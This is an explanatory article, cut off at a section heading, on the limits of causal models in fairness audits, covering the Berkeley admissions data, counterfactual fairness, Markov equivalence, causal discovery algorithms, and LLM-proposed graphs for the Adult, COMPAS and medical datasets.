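# The limits of causal models in fairness audits: assumptions that data cannot test and the modelling of race and sex

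## What a causal fairness audit measures

In a causal fairness audit, an auditor investigates whether a person's race, sex or similar category (the *protected attribute*) affected a decision about that person, such as a university admission, a loan or a risk score in a criminal court. A committee or a computer program may have made the decision. Auditors can seldom run experiments on real decisions, so they combine records of past decisions with a *causal graph*, a diagram with no loops whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. Most of the mathematics comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and machine learning researchers began using it in the late 2010s to define fair predictions. The result of an audit depends on the graph as much as on the records, and the auditor has to supply much of the graph from outside the data.

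### The Berkeley admissions figures

The field's standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the fall of 1973. Berkeley admitted about 44.2% of its 8,442 male applicants and about 34.6% of its 4,321 female applicants, according to *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025). In 1975, Peter Bickel and two colleagues examined the records by department and found no significant gap within departments. Women had applied in larger proportions to departments that rejected most applicants. Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when a difference in the combined data disappears or reverses within subgroups.

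Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for the six largest departments:

| Department | Share of men admitted | Share of women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
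| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. To remove the effect of where people applied, Freedman and colleagues weighted each department's admission rates for men and women by its total number of applicants. The weighted averages were 39% for men and 43% for women.

One calculation shows an advantage for men and the other an advantage for women, but neither shows whether sex affected anyone's admission. Committees that ignored sex could have produced these departmental rates, but so could committees that held women to a higher standard, if the women who applied to a given department were better qualified than the men. The records don't include applicants' qualifications, so they can't rule out either explanation.

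### The graph and its equations

The usual graph for Berkeley has three variables and three arrows: from sex to department, from department to admission, and from sex to admission. It becomes a *structural causal model* once the auditor adds an equation for each variable and a distribution for the unmeasured influences, known as the noise. In the version that Bhadane and colleagues use, with S for sex, D for department and A for admission, the equations are

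S = f₁(U₁), D = f₂(S, U₂), A = f₃(S, D, U₃).

The U terms are independent noise. U₂ might stand for an applicant's interest in a subject and U₃ for the impression she made in her interview.

An *intervention* on a variable replaces its equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Setting S to "male" for every applicant is different from selecting the men in the records, because those men may differ from the women in ways that sex did not cause.

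A *mediator* is a variable through which one variable affects another. For example, department is a mediator between sex and admission. A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables, which makes them associated even if neither affects the other. A *collider* is a common effect of two variables, so an arrow from each points to it. Two causes that are unrelated in the population become related among people who share a value of the collider.

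Department is a collider if something besides sex also influences it. Suppose that half of all men and half of all women are well prepared. Men apply to engineering regardless of their preparation, but women apply only if they are well prepared. The committee admits 60% of well-prepared men and 20% of other men, and it lowers every woman's chance of admission by 20 percentage points. The department then admits 40% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants, even though the committee discriminated against every woman who applied.

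The statistician William Kruskal put an objection of this kind to Bickel in the 1970s, with state of residence as the hidden common cause of department and admission. Bhadane and colleagues worked out what can still be concluded if the graph allows for such a cause. Their test is an inequality that must hold if sex has no direct effect on admission. For each department, they calculate the share of all male applicants who applied there and were admitted, and the same share for women, and take the larger. They add the larger of the corresponding shares for rejected applicants, and the sum cannot exceed 1. The six-department data passed in every one of a million random draws. A pass means only that some model without a direct effect fits the data. Models with a direct effect fit as well, and Bhadane and colleagues conclude that fairness at Berkeley is "undecidable" from these records. The data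 could not have failed the test, because the sum can exceed 1 only if the percentages of men and women applying to one department total more than 100%, and the highest such total among the six is 44%.

### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Auditors use the graph to divide a group difference into three parts. The *direct effect* is the part they assign to the attribute itself, the *indirect effect* is the part that runs through mediators, and the *spurious effect* is the part due to common causes. The usual Berkeley graph has no common causes, so the gap there has only direct and indirect parts.

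*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) explains the two main ways to define the direct part. The *controlled* direct effect compares admissions when every applicant reports being male with admissions when every applicant reports being female, if everyone is forced to apply to the mathematics department. The *natural* direct effect makes the same comparison, but applicants keep the department they would have chosen anyway.

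If department and admission have no hidden common cause, the natural direct effect can be calculated from the table. Applying the men's admission rates to the women's actual choices of department leaves the women's overall rate at about 30%, so the direct effect is zero and the whole gap of 14 points (44.5% against 30.3%) is due to department choice. Applying the women's rates to the men's choices raises the men's overall rate from 44.5% to 51.5%, a direct effect of 7 points in favour of women. Both calculations use the same data and the same graph. Most of the difference between their results comes from department A, which few women chose but which admitted women at a much higher rate than men. These averages can also hide opposing effects, since a department that favours men may cancel out one that favours women.

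### The standard fairness model

Most audits involve many more variables, and deciding on an arrow for every pair is laborious. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, proposed a template called the *standard fairness model*, which only requires the auditor to sort the variables into four groups: the protected attribute X; the confounders Z, which X does not influence; the mediators W, which X may influence; and the outcome Y. X and Z may each affect W and Y, and W may affect Y. X and Z may also be associated for reasons outside the graph. The template leaves open the arrows within each group but excludes any other hidden common cause between the groups.

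Their example with all four groups is COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict reoffending. Race is the attribute, age and sex are the confounders, and juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge are the mediators. The tool was 9 percentage points more likely to classify non-white than white defendants as high-risk, and the audit divides this difference into parts.

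Under the template every part of the gap is *identifiable*, meaning that the data together with the stated assumptions fix it to a single value. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, set out the formulas in compact form:

- total variation = P(y | x₁) − P(y | x₀)
- total effect = Σ over z of [P(y | x₁, z) − P(y | x₀, z)] · P(z)
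- spurious effect = total variation − total effect

A causal fairness audit starts with the raw gap in outcomes between two groups. It calculates the total effect by comparing the groups within each level of the confounders and averaging over the whole population. The rest of the raw gap is spurious. Similar sums over the mediators divide the total effect into direct and indirect parts.

The result of an audit can depend on which variables are treated as confounders and which as mediators. Berarducci and colleagues ran the template on the Adult dataset, a standard file of US census records, to ask whether sex affects the chance of a low income. With education as the confounder and weekly hours as the mediator, the gap between women and men was about 19 points, of which about 16 were direct. With relationship status and native country as confounders, and hours and occupation as mediators,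 the gap was about 17 points and 97% of it was spurious. They read the second result as showing no substantial discrimination, which is hard to accept because relationship status in this dataset takes values such as "husband" and "wife". These values come close to recording a person's sex, so treating relationship status as a confounder counts most of the contribution of sex as spurious.

### Counterfactual fairness

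Effects of this kind are averages over groups. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a definition for individuals. A predictor Ŷ is *counterfactually fair* if, for every person with features X = x and attribute A = a, and for every other value a′ that the attribute can take,

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y. Here Ŷ(A←a′) is the prediction the person would have received had an intervention set the attribute to a′. Put plainly, the prediction would have been the same had the person's protected attribute been different. The terms after the vertical bar describe the person as he or she actually is, and they are identical on both sides. The comparison is therefore between one person and the same person under another category, and no similar-looking member of the other group comes into it.

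Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, give a small example, which they base loosely on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. A tax authority's program predicts fraud from income, on a scale from 0 to 1. The auditor assumes that income = 0.5 + 0.2 × nationality + noise, where nationality is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9. His counterfactual takes three steps, which Pearl named abduction, action and prediction:

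1. Infer the noise: 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2.
2. Change the attribute: set nationality to 0 and keep Bob's noise at 0.2.
3. Recompute: 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7.

The auditor then runs the program on both incomes. Bob's fraud score is 0.2 at an income of 0.9, and the program treats him fairly if an income of 0.7 gets about the same score. If the score is 1.1 minus income, Bob would score 0.4 as an immigrant, and the program fails the audit even though nationality is not an input. A program that used only the noise term would pass. Kusner and colleagues prove more generally that any predictor built solely from variables that the attribute does not influence is counterfactually fair.

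"Counterfactual Fairness" tests a causal model on records of 21,790 American law students. It assumes that race and sex influence entrance scores and college grades, subtracts the part of each that race and sex predict, and uses the remainders to forecast first-year grades. The forecasting error was 0.918, modestly higher than the 0.873 from a model that used all the variables. The equations must be right for the remainders to describe something about the student that race and sex did not affect.

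### Demographic parity and the turn to causal definitions

*Demographic parity* requires equal average predictions or decision rates across groups: P(Ŷ | A = 0) = P(Ŷ | A = 1). Checking it requires only the decisions and the group labels, not a causal graph. Berkeley's 1973 admissions decisions fail it by almost ten percentage points.

Researchers turned to causal definitions partly because different processes can produce the same gap. Plečko and Bareinboim construct two imaginary colleges. In both, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to the sciences and the rest to the arts. The first college admits 80% of science applicants and 10% of arts applicants and ignores sex. The second ignores department and admits 24% of men and 10% of women. In both colleges, the admission rate is 14 points higher for men, but this gap is wholly indirect in the first and wholly direct in the second. Comparing admission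 rates within departments would distinguish the two colleges, but only if we assume that nothing hidden influences both department and admission.

Parity can also hold where a causal analysis finds a difference. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, describe a hypothetical program that fires teachers, and ask whether it penalises those whose classes started the year with low marks. It fires 5.8% of them and 5.8% of teachers with strong classes. The school's neighbourhood is a confounder, since it influences both the level of the class and the firing decision. In rich neighbourhoods the program fires 25% of teachers with weak classes and under 7% of the others, but few weak classes are in rich neighbourhoods, so this gap has little effect on the overall rates. When both groups of teachers are given the same mix of neighbourhoods,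 the firing rates become 13% for those with weak classes and 4.4% for the others. Makhlouf and colleagues also favour causal definitions because American plaintiffs who claim disparate treatment have to demonstrate a causal connection between the attribute and the decision. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, mention a cruder defect of parity: an institution can satisfy it by choosing carefully from one group and at random from the other.

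Some researchers doubt that the causal definition adds much. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that any algorithm satisfying demographic parity can be made counterfactually fair with a trivial modification. Silva (2024), one of Kusner's co-authors, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that the first claim holds only for a simple kind of causal graph and that the second is wrong.

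A variation on Bob's case shows why. A score that measures how far each person's income lies from their group's average satisfies parity. Under the equation above, this score equals the noise, so Bob scores 0.2 under either nationality and the score is counterfactually fair. In an alternative model, the noise has the opposite sign for immigrants, so whatever raises a local's income lowers an immigrant's. If the noise is symmetric around zero, each group has the same distribution of incomes under both models, even in an experiment that assigned nationality at random. But in the second model Bob's counterfactual income is 0.3 and his score as an immigrant is −0.2, so the score is not counterfactually fair. Parity therefore guarantees counterfactual fairness only under an assumption about the noise that no data can check.

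### What the auditor has to assume

The records alone do not establish a causal model's arrows, missing arrows, equations or noise terms. Time order supports some of the arrows, because an admission decision cannot change the department an applicant has already chosen. A missing arrow is a stronger claim than an arrow, as Plečko and Bareinboim stress, because it rules out an influence that an arrow would only allow. The equations and noise terms are further assumptions, which Kusner and colleagues concede are in general unfalsifiable even with experimental data on every variable.

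The auditor also has to define the attribute. "Sex" might mean the box an applicant ticked, which could influence a committee but not the applicant's interest in engineering. It might also mean a whole upbringing, which could influence that interest. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that sex can be separated at all from what causal graphs list as its effects.

Last, someone has to decide which paths count as unfair, and that choice can reverse the Berkeley verdict even when the graph and the data stay the same. Basic counterfactual fairness counts every path from sex to admission as unfair. Bhadane and colleagues show that on the usual graph it implies demographic parity, so Berkeley fails. Kusner and colleagues also offer a variant that exempts the path through department. Testing this variant on the same graph amounts to comparing men and women within departments, and Berkeley passes on Bickel's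 figures.

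## Why data alone cannot choose the causal graph

The Berkeley records are consistent with both a fair committee and an unfair one, and the same problem arises with causal graphs in general. A graph implies that certain variables are independent of each other, which an auditor can check in the data. If any of these independences fails, the graph is wrong. If they all hold, the graph is one of a set that fit the data, and others in the set may differ on whether the protected attribute affects the decision.

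### How data can refute a graph

If sex influenced admission at Berkeley only through the choice of department, and the variables had no hidden common causes, each department would admit men and women at the same rate, apart from chance. Department A, an exception to Bickel's general finding, admitted women at a rate 20 percentage points higher than men. The difference is about five standard errors, so the records refute a causal graph with these assumptions.

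The auditor could repair the graph by adding an arrow from sex to admission. Adding a hidden common cause of department and admission would also repair it, as the test by Bhadane and colleagues showed. The graph with the extra arrow and no hidden cause has an arrow between every pair of variables. It implies no independences, so no records of sex, department and admission could refute it.

The *Markov property* links graphs to independences. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) states it in terms of paths. A path is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Holding a mediator or a common cause fixed blocks the paths that run through it. A collider, by contrast, blocks a path unless it or one of its effects is held fixed. If a set of variables blocks every path between two others, those two must be independent among people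 who share the same values of the set.

### Markov equivalence

Suppose a bank's records contain each applicant's religion, neighbourhood and loan decision, and that religion and the decision are unrelated among people from the same neighbourhood. Two graphs would explain this:

- religion → neighbourhood → decision
- religion ← neighbourhood → decision

In the upper graph, people's religion influences where they live, and the bank favours some neighbourhoods, so any gap in its decisions between religious groups is an indirect effect of religion. In the lower graph, the neighbourhood where people grew up influences both their religion and the bank's decision, and the whole gap is spurious. Both graphs imply the same single independence, so loan records cannot distinguish them, however many there are.

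Statisticians call such graphs *Markov equivalent*, and a complete set of them a *Markov equivalence class*. Without hidden variables, two graphs are equivalent if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them. A graph in which religion and the bank's decision both influenced neighbourhood would have a collider at neighbourhood, so it would be in a different class. It implies that religion and the decision are unrelated in the whole population but usually related within a neighbourhood, and data could contradict that.

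The usual Berkeley graph connects every pair of its three variables. So do five other graphs, one for each of the other orders in which the variables could influence each other. All six graphs are equivalent, but the time order of the variables is enough to select the usual one. The loan records don't establish a time order if they contain only one address for each applicant and no date for when the applicant moved there.

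### Faithfulness

The Markov property lets an auditor infer independences from a graph. To infer a missing arrow from an independence, the auditor must also assume *faithfulness*, which means that the data contain no independences except those the graph implies.

Faithfulness fails when two influences cancel each other out. In the imaginary engineering department described earlier, the committee's discrimination against women offset the advantage of their better preparation, so sex and admission are independent in the department's records. An auditor who assumed faithfulness would conclude that sex had no effect on the committee.

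Exact cancellation would be unlikely in most natural systems. Kilbertus argues that it is much more likely in a fairness audit, because developers design predictors and may tune them so that one influence of the protected attribute offsets another. If a developer adjusts a program until two groups have the same scores, the program's output will be independent of the attribute even though the attribute influences it along several paths.

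Kilbertus also proves that identical data can support opposite verdicts about a predictor. The proof uses two models with the same five variables: a protected attribute, the true outcome, two features, and the most accurate possible prediction of the outcome. The auditor accepts feature 1 as a legitimate basis for decisions but not feature 2. In the first model, the attribute influences the outcome only through feature 1, and the auditor has no objection to the best predictor because it uses feature 1 alone. In the second model, the attribute influences the outcome directly, and the best predictor is the sum of the attribute and feature 2. That sum always equals feature 1, so the predictions match. All five variables have the same joint distribution in both models, but only the second predictor discriminates. The two graphs are not Markov equivalent, and their distributions can match only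 because faithfulness fails.

### Two models with identical data

Hidden common causes create a problem even with two variables. Suppose that a lender approves everyone who has a steady job and refuses everyone else. A is the applicant's group, and X is 1 for people with a steady job and 0 for the rest. The records look like this:

| | Steady job (X = 1) | No steady job (X = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (A = 1) | 40% | 10% |
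| Group 0 (A = 0) | 20% | 30% |

In Model 1, group membership affects employment. Half of the population is in each group, and the chance of a steady job is 0.8 for group 1 and 0.4 for group 0. An intervention that put everyone in group 1 would produce an employment rate 0.4 higher than one that put everyone in group 0.

In Model 2, group membership has no effect on anything. A hidden variable U, which might stand for growing up in a prosperous region, equals 1 for half of the population. People with U = 1 have a 0.9 chance of being in group 1 and a 0.85 chance of a steady job. For people with U = 0, the chances are 0.1 and 0.35. Nine-tenths of group 1 therefore have U = 1, and one-tenth of group 0 do:

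- P(X = 1 | A = 1) = 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.8
- P(X = 1 | A = 0) = 0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.4

The four percentages in the table are the same under both models, but the effect of A is 0.4 in Model 1 and zero in Model 2. The lender's rule violates demographic parity by 40 points under both models. It violates counterfactual fairness only in Model 1, because in Model 2 nobody's job would have been different if they had belonged to the other group.

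More records would only make the four percentages more precise. Measuring U would help, because Model 2 implies that A and X are independent among people with the same U. But this independence would also hold if group membership influenced U and U influenced employment, so the auditor would still need to know whether U or group membership came first.

Models other than 1 and 2 are also possible. The data do not show whether people in group 0 would have had steady jobs if they had been in group 1. The employment rate with everyone in group 1 could therefore be anywhere from 40%, if none of them would have, to 90%, if all of them would have. By the same reasoning, the rate with everyone in group 0 lies between 20% and 70%. Without an assumption about hidden causes, the effect of A could be anything from −0.3 to 0.7. For a yes-or-no outcome, a range calculated this way always includes zero.

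### What an experiment would leave open

If an experimenter could assign A at random, this would rule out Model 2, and an employment gap of 0.4 between the groups would be the average effect of A. The experiment still would not show how many people's employment depended on their group, because each person would be observed in only one group.

Two populations that would produce the same experimental result are as follows:

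| How a person's employment depends on the group | Population P | Population Q |
|---|---|---|
| Steady job in either group | 40% | 20% |
| Steady job only in group 1 | 40% | 60% |
| Steady job only in group 0 | 0% | 20% |
| No steady job in either group | 20% | 0% |

In both populations, 80% of people would have a steady job if they were in group 1, and 40% would if they were in group 0. The share whose employment would change with their group is 40% in population P and 80% in population Q. These are the lowest and highest shares consistent with the experiment.

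The uncertainty is greater for some individuals, such as a person in group 1 who had no steady job and whom the lender refused. In population P, this person would have had no steady job in group 0 either, but in population Q, they would certainly have had one and the lender would have approved the loan. An auditor could exclude population Q by assuming that nobody does worse in group 1 than in group 0, but the experiment can't test that assumption.

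Counterfactual fairness is a requirement about individuals, so this affects it more than average measures. Bob's case had a single answer only because the auditor assumed an equation for income. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) notes that data usually do not determine a single value for a counterfactual probability, even when the auditor knows the true graph, and calculates ranges instead.

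### How algorithms search for a graph

*Causal discovery* means using an algorithm to infer a causal graph, or a set of them, from data. Three algorithms appear repeatedly in fairness research.

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts with a line between every pair of variables. It deletes a line if the two variables are independent given some set of the others. It then looks for colliders. If two variables both have a line to a third but not to each other, and the set that made them independent did not include the third, arrows must run from both of them into the third. PC adds any other arrowheads needed to avoid loops or new colliders and leaves the remaining lines undirected.

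GES (greedy equivalence search) instead gives each graph a score, which is higher for a closer fit to the data and lower for extra arrows. It adds arrows until the score stops improving and then removes arrows in the same way. Both PC and GES assume that the variables have no hidden common causes. FCI (fast causal inference) extends PC to allow for such hidden causes and marks the ends of an arrow as undetermined when the data don't settle them.

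In the lender example, PC would connect group membership to employment. If the auditor specified that group membership came first, PC would draw an arrow from A to X, and the effect would be 0.4. PC excludes Model 2 by assumption, whereas FCI would rule out neither model.

Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, tested the algorithms PC, GES and FCI on 100,000 artificial records from a known graph with six variables and seven arrows. All three found the seven connections but could determine the direction of only four. No amount of extra data would have settled the other three, because a graph with some of the arrows reversed and the weights and noise adjusted can produce exactly the same distribution.

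A fourth algorithm, LiNGAM, can do better by using the shape of the noise. It assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise that does not follow a bell curve. Under that assumption, the error left after predicting an effect from its cause is independent of the cause, but this independence fails when the cause is predicted from the effect. LiNGAM recovered the whole graph when Binkytė and colleagues used uniform noise. With bell-curve noise, it still gave every arrow a direction but got the graph wrong. They couldn't use it on the standard fairness datasets, which mix numbers with categories.

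### Learned graphs of the Adult data

In an October 2026 demonstration in *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues ran PC, GES and FCI on the same variables from the Adult census file. They looked for directed paths from race, sex, age and marital status to salary, which the file records as above or below $50,000.

PC produced a direct arrow from sex to salary and several indirect paths, through marital status, relationship, type of employer and weekly hours. GES also produced a direct arrow from sex, but no path from race to salary. FCI left the roles of race, sex and age unresolved, and its only fully directed path ran from marital status to salary. None of the paths from the four attributes appeared in all three graphs.

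An auditor who had run only GES might have reported that race does not affect salary. Zanna and colleagues distinguish this from the weaker statement that one algorithm found no path from race to salary among the variables in the file. The file omits inherited wealth and discrimination by employers, for example. Zanna and colleagues recommend that auditors record disagreements between algorithms on a standard form called a Causal Card. They don't argue that the three graphs are equally credible, and they did not calculate the size of the effect each graph implies.

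Zanna and Sano (2025), in *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring*, did calculate effects. They obtained graphs of the Adult data from PC, from GES and from the language model GPT-4, which they questioned in three different ways. For each graph, they counted the paths from age, sex and race to salary and added up the effects:

| Source of the graph | Direct paths | Indirect paths | Total effect |
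|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 1 | 32 | 0.386 |
| GES | 2 | 5 | 0.214 |
| GPT-4, one pair of variables at a time | 3 | 401 | 0.389 |
| GPT-4, one variable at a time | 0 | 11 | 0.0001 |
| GPT-4, with statistics to choose the questions | 1 | 0 | 0.008 |

The total effect of the three attributes ranges from almost nothing to nearly 0.4. PC and the pair-by-pair questions gave almost the same total, but one graph has 33 paths and the other has 404. Nobody knows the correct graph for the Adult data, so we can't tell from this comparison which method came closest. Zanna and Sano's own method, in the last row, had the best overall accuracy on two medical networks with known graphs, but they acknowledge that its graph of the Adult data misses race.

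The choice of variables also affects the graph. Binkytė and colleagues ran PC, GES and FCI on seven variables from the Adult data, leaving out race, occupation and relationship status, and none of the three algorithms produced a direct arrow from sex to income. With the larger set of variables in *Causal Humility*, both PC and GES produced that arrow. An auditor who regards any direct effect of sex as discrimination would therefore reach opposite conclusions from the two sets of variables, even when using the same algorithm and the same census file.

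### Learned graphs of the COMPAS data

Binkytė and colleagues also studied the Broward County COMPAS records, with race, sex, age, prior offences and reoffending within two years as the variables. The outcome was reoffending, not the COMPAS score. PC and FCI produced a direct arrow from race to reoffending, but GES did not. The estimated total effect of race ranged from 0.050 to 0.125, depending on the graph. The highest value equals the raw gap in reoffending between white and non-white defendants, because it comes from graphs in which race has no confounders.

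Results also varied within a single Markov equivalence class. The PC algorithm left the lines from race to age and sex undirected, so Binkytė and colleagues tried the possible directions. They counted age and sex as unacceptable mediators. If race influences both, the indirect discrimination through them is 0.096 against non-white defendants. Reversing the arrow between race and age changes it to 0.064 in their favour.

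Time order can't settle the direction of that arrow, and neither direction makes much sense, because race and age don't affect each other. The two may be associated in these records because the police arrest people of different races at different ages, in which case the association comes from how people came to be in the records. PC can't represent this, and it forces a choice between two wrong arrows, even though the sign of the result depends on which one is chosen.

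Rho and colleagues applied FCI to the COMPAS score itself. African-American defendants were 25.4 percentage points more likely than all other defendants to receive a high score, defined as a score above 5. The comparison group and cutoff explain why this figure differs from the 9-point gap in the audit described earlier. The researchers used time order to exclude some arrows, such as one from the current charge to prior offences, and allowed hidden common causes wherever FCI's output left them possible.

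The resulting graph has no directed path from race to the score. The direct and indirect effects of race are therefore zero before anyone estimates them, and COMPAS passes the test of counterfactual fairness. The entire gap of 0.254 is spurious, with a 95% interval from 0.235 to 0.277.

Many audits make race a root of the graph, meaning that race has no causes and shares none with other variables. Such a graph would attribute the same gap differently, because the total effect of race would equal the raw gap and all 0.254 would be causal. If the graph also had an arrow between every pair of variables, it would fit any records, so the COMPAS data can't refute it. Bareinboim's earlier audit with Plečko treated prior offences as a mediator between race and the score. Rho and colleagues draw the same path in their introductory diagram and suggest that biased judges could produce it, but their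 learned graph omits it.

They do not conclude that COMPAS is fair. They think the spurious effect should still count as unfair when the outcome is an algorithm's score, because the algorithm may be using information such as a defendant's postcode to treat African-Americans worse. This concern is reasonable, but it means that passing the counterfactual test did little to settle whether COMPAS is fair. They also describe the 0.254 as how much a person's chance of a high score would rise if that person had been African-American. But on their graph, changing a person's race would not change their score, so the figure can only be a comparison between different people.

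Their method can combine results from several graphs, but the COMPAS analysis used one graph for each attribute. Even with a single graph, some of the ranges were wide. The raw gap between men and women was 0.063, and the spurious part could lie anywhere from −0.128 to 0.152. The results for age are inconsistent. In the main analysis, the direct effect of being over 30 is between −0.235 and 0.001, which suggests that older defendants get lower scores. A later calculation for the same arrow gives −0.004 to 0.098. One table reverses the comparison, from old to young, but this doesn't explain the disagreement. The paper is therefore not good evidence about the direction of the age effect.

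Rho and colleagues also tried their method on 50,000 simulated records from a model without hidden common causes. FCI and the background knowledge together could not rule out such causes, so the learned graph included two. The resulting ranges still contained the true effects.

### Experts and background knowledge

An auditor can also ask an expert to draw the graph. In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) compared an expert's graph with graphs that algorithms learned from data on 299 heart-failure patients, with sex as the protected attribute and death as the outcome. Of the 27 connections in the expert's graph, LiNGAM recovered ten, PC and FCI seven each, and GES six.

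The researchers then estimated the effects of sex under the expert's graph and under FCI's. The direct effect changed from −6.9% to 3.2% and the indirect effect from −4.5% to 5.0%. These reversals are weak evidence, since the standard deviations under the expert's graph were above 39 percentage points. The variables' roles also changed, and that change doesn't depend on the estimates. Ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat, was the only mediator left under FCI's graph. Every other mediator in the expert's graph became a confounder, so any contribution it made to the gap moved from the indirect effect to the spurious one.

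The expert's graph is not a secure standard either. One specialist drew it with the help of the medical literature, after the data had been collected. It also contains loops, which a causal graph cannot have.

Defenders of causal audits reply that auditors can combine data with background knowledge. Cohausz, in *Causal Graphs and Fairness in Machine Learning*, adapted causal discovery algorithms to include the background knowledge naturally available in fairness problems, and found that this produced more accurate graphs and better fairness assessments. Such knowledge is often uncontroversial. For example, a person's salary cannot influence their age, and an arrest cannot influence where the defendant was born.

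Background knowledge helps, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. Binkytė and colleagues and Rho and colleagues both imposed time order on the COMPAS variables, and their graphs still disagreed about race. Time order can rule out an arrow from a later variable to an earlier one, but it can't show that an arrow in the permitted direction exists or that the two variables have no hidden common cause. The auditor could go further and assume that race is a root, so that every variable associated with race is an effect of it. That would settle many arrows at once, but the auditor would be assuming much of what the audit was meant to find out.

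### Graphs proposed by language models

A language model can propose a graph from variable names and descriptions, without data. Its proposals reflect what people have written about causes, so they are closer to an expert's opinion than to a statistical test. They may be useful where the literature agrees. On disputed questions, such as whether race influences a particular employer's decisions, the model can draw only on the same conflicting views that the auditor faces.

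In a separate paper, *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) examined whether a generally accurate graph also gives the right fairness verdict. They used a published graph of Alzheimer's disease with 11 variables and 19 arrows, and 100 artificial records that matched it. In this graph, sex affects a patient's cognitive test score by a single path, through brain volume. The estimated effect was −0.572, and its 95% interval excluded zero.

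The researchers asked GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to build the graph in three ways: one pair of variables at a time, one variable at a time, and by proposing several complete graphs, then merging and editing them. They repeated each method five times and estimated the effect of sex from every graph. Twelve of the 15 runs led to a different conclusion from the published graph, with 11 showing no effect and one showing an effect in the opposite direction. A stronger model might do better, and the study covers only one path in one graph.

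GES reached the correct verdict from the 100 records, but largely by accident. It found nine routes from sex to the test score. It gave the true route the wrong sign, and the total was negative only because the other routes outweighed the true one.

The method that merged complete graphs had the best average accuracy of the three, but all five of its runs gave the wrong verdict. In four of them, sex had no outgoing arrows, so its estimated effect was exactly zero. The model had usually proposed some arrows from sex at the start. In the editing step, the researchers told it to remove arrows with weak justification, and in three runs it deleted every remaining arrow from sex. Leaving out the arrow from sex to brain volume barely lowers a graph's accuracy score, because it is only one of 19 arrows, but it removes the whole effect that a fairness audit would look for.

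## Treating race or sex as if it were assigned at random

Researchers in causal fairness usually draw the causal graph themselves instead of learning it from data, and they nearly always make two assumptions. The *root-node assumption* is that the protected attribute has no cause in the graph and shares no cause with the other variables. *Independent noise* means that the unmeasured influences on the variables are unrelated to one another and to the attribute. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, showed that a model with both assumptions treats the attribute as if an experimenter had assigned it by lottery. The assumptions seem harmless because nothing in a student's record caused that student's sex.

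### The law school graph

Their main example is the law school data that Kusner and colleagues used. The Law School Admission Council surveyed students at 163 American law schools and recorded their race, sex, college grades, admission test (LSAT) scores and first-year grades. In the graph, race and sex each have arrows to college grades, test scores and first-year grades, and no arrow points to race or sex.

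Kusner and colleagues fitted two versions of this model. One uses the remainders described earlier, which are the parts of the grades and scores that race and sex do not predict. The other adds a hidden variable, the student's knowledge K, which influences all three measures. With R for race and S for sex, its equation for college grades is

college grades = b + w₁K + w₂R + w₃S + noise.

K follows the same bell curve for every race and both sexes. The predictor of first-year grades uses only an estimate of K. Its error was 0.929, slightly higher than the 0.918 obtained using the remainders.

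In the remainder version, the noise terms may be correlated with each other but not with race or sex. The argument of Fawkes and colleagues requires no further independence.

### From the two assumptions to ignorability

Let A be the attribute, X the student's grades and test score, and U the noise, so that the model is X = f(A, U). If an intervention set A to the value a, the student's grades and score would be X(a) = f(a, U). Since a is now the same for everyone, X(a) differs between students only because U does. U is unrelated to A, and therefore

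X(a) is independent of A, for every value a.

This condition, called *ignorability*, means that group membership is unrelated to how people would turn out under either category. In a drug trial, random assignment makes it true. On average, the patients who received the placebo would have done as well on the drug as the patients who received the drug, so the difference between the groups measures the drug's effect.

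Sex was not assigned at random in the law school data. Ignorability there means that if the men who applied had been born female, they would all still have gone to college and taken the LSAT, and as a group they would have had the same grades and scores as the women who applied.

Fawkes and colleagues ask the reader to imagine the same data from the 1950s. Most men at college then would probably not have gone if they had been born female, so they would have had no college grades. The effect is presumably weaker today, but any pressure that keeps women away from law would have stopped some of the men surveyed from applying if they had been born female. The survey also covers only students who enrolled, so admissions committees had already filtered them by the same grades and scores.

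### How selection breaks ignorability

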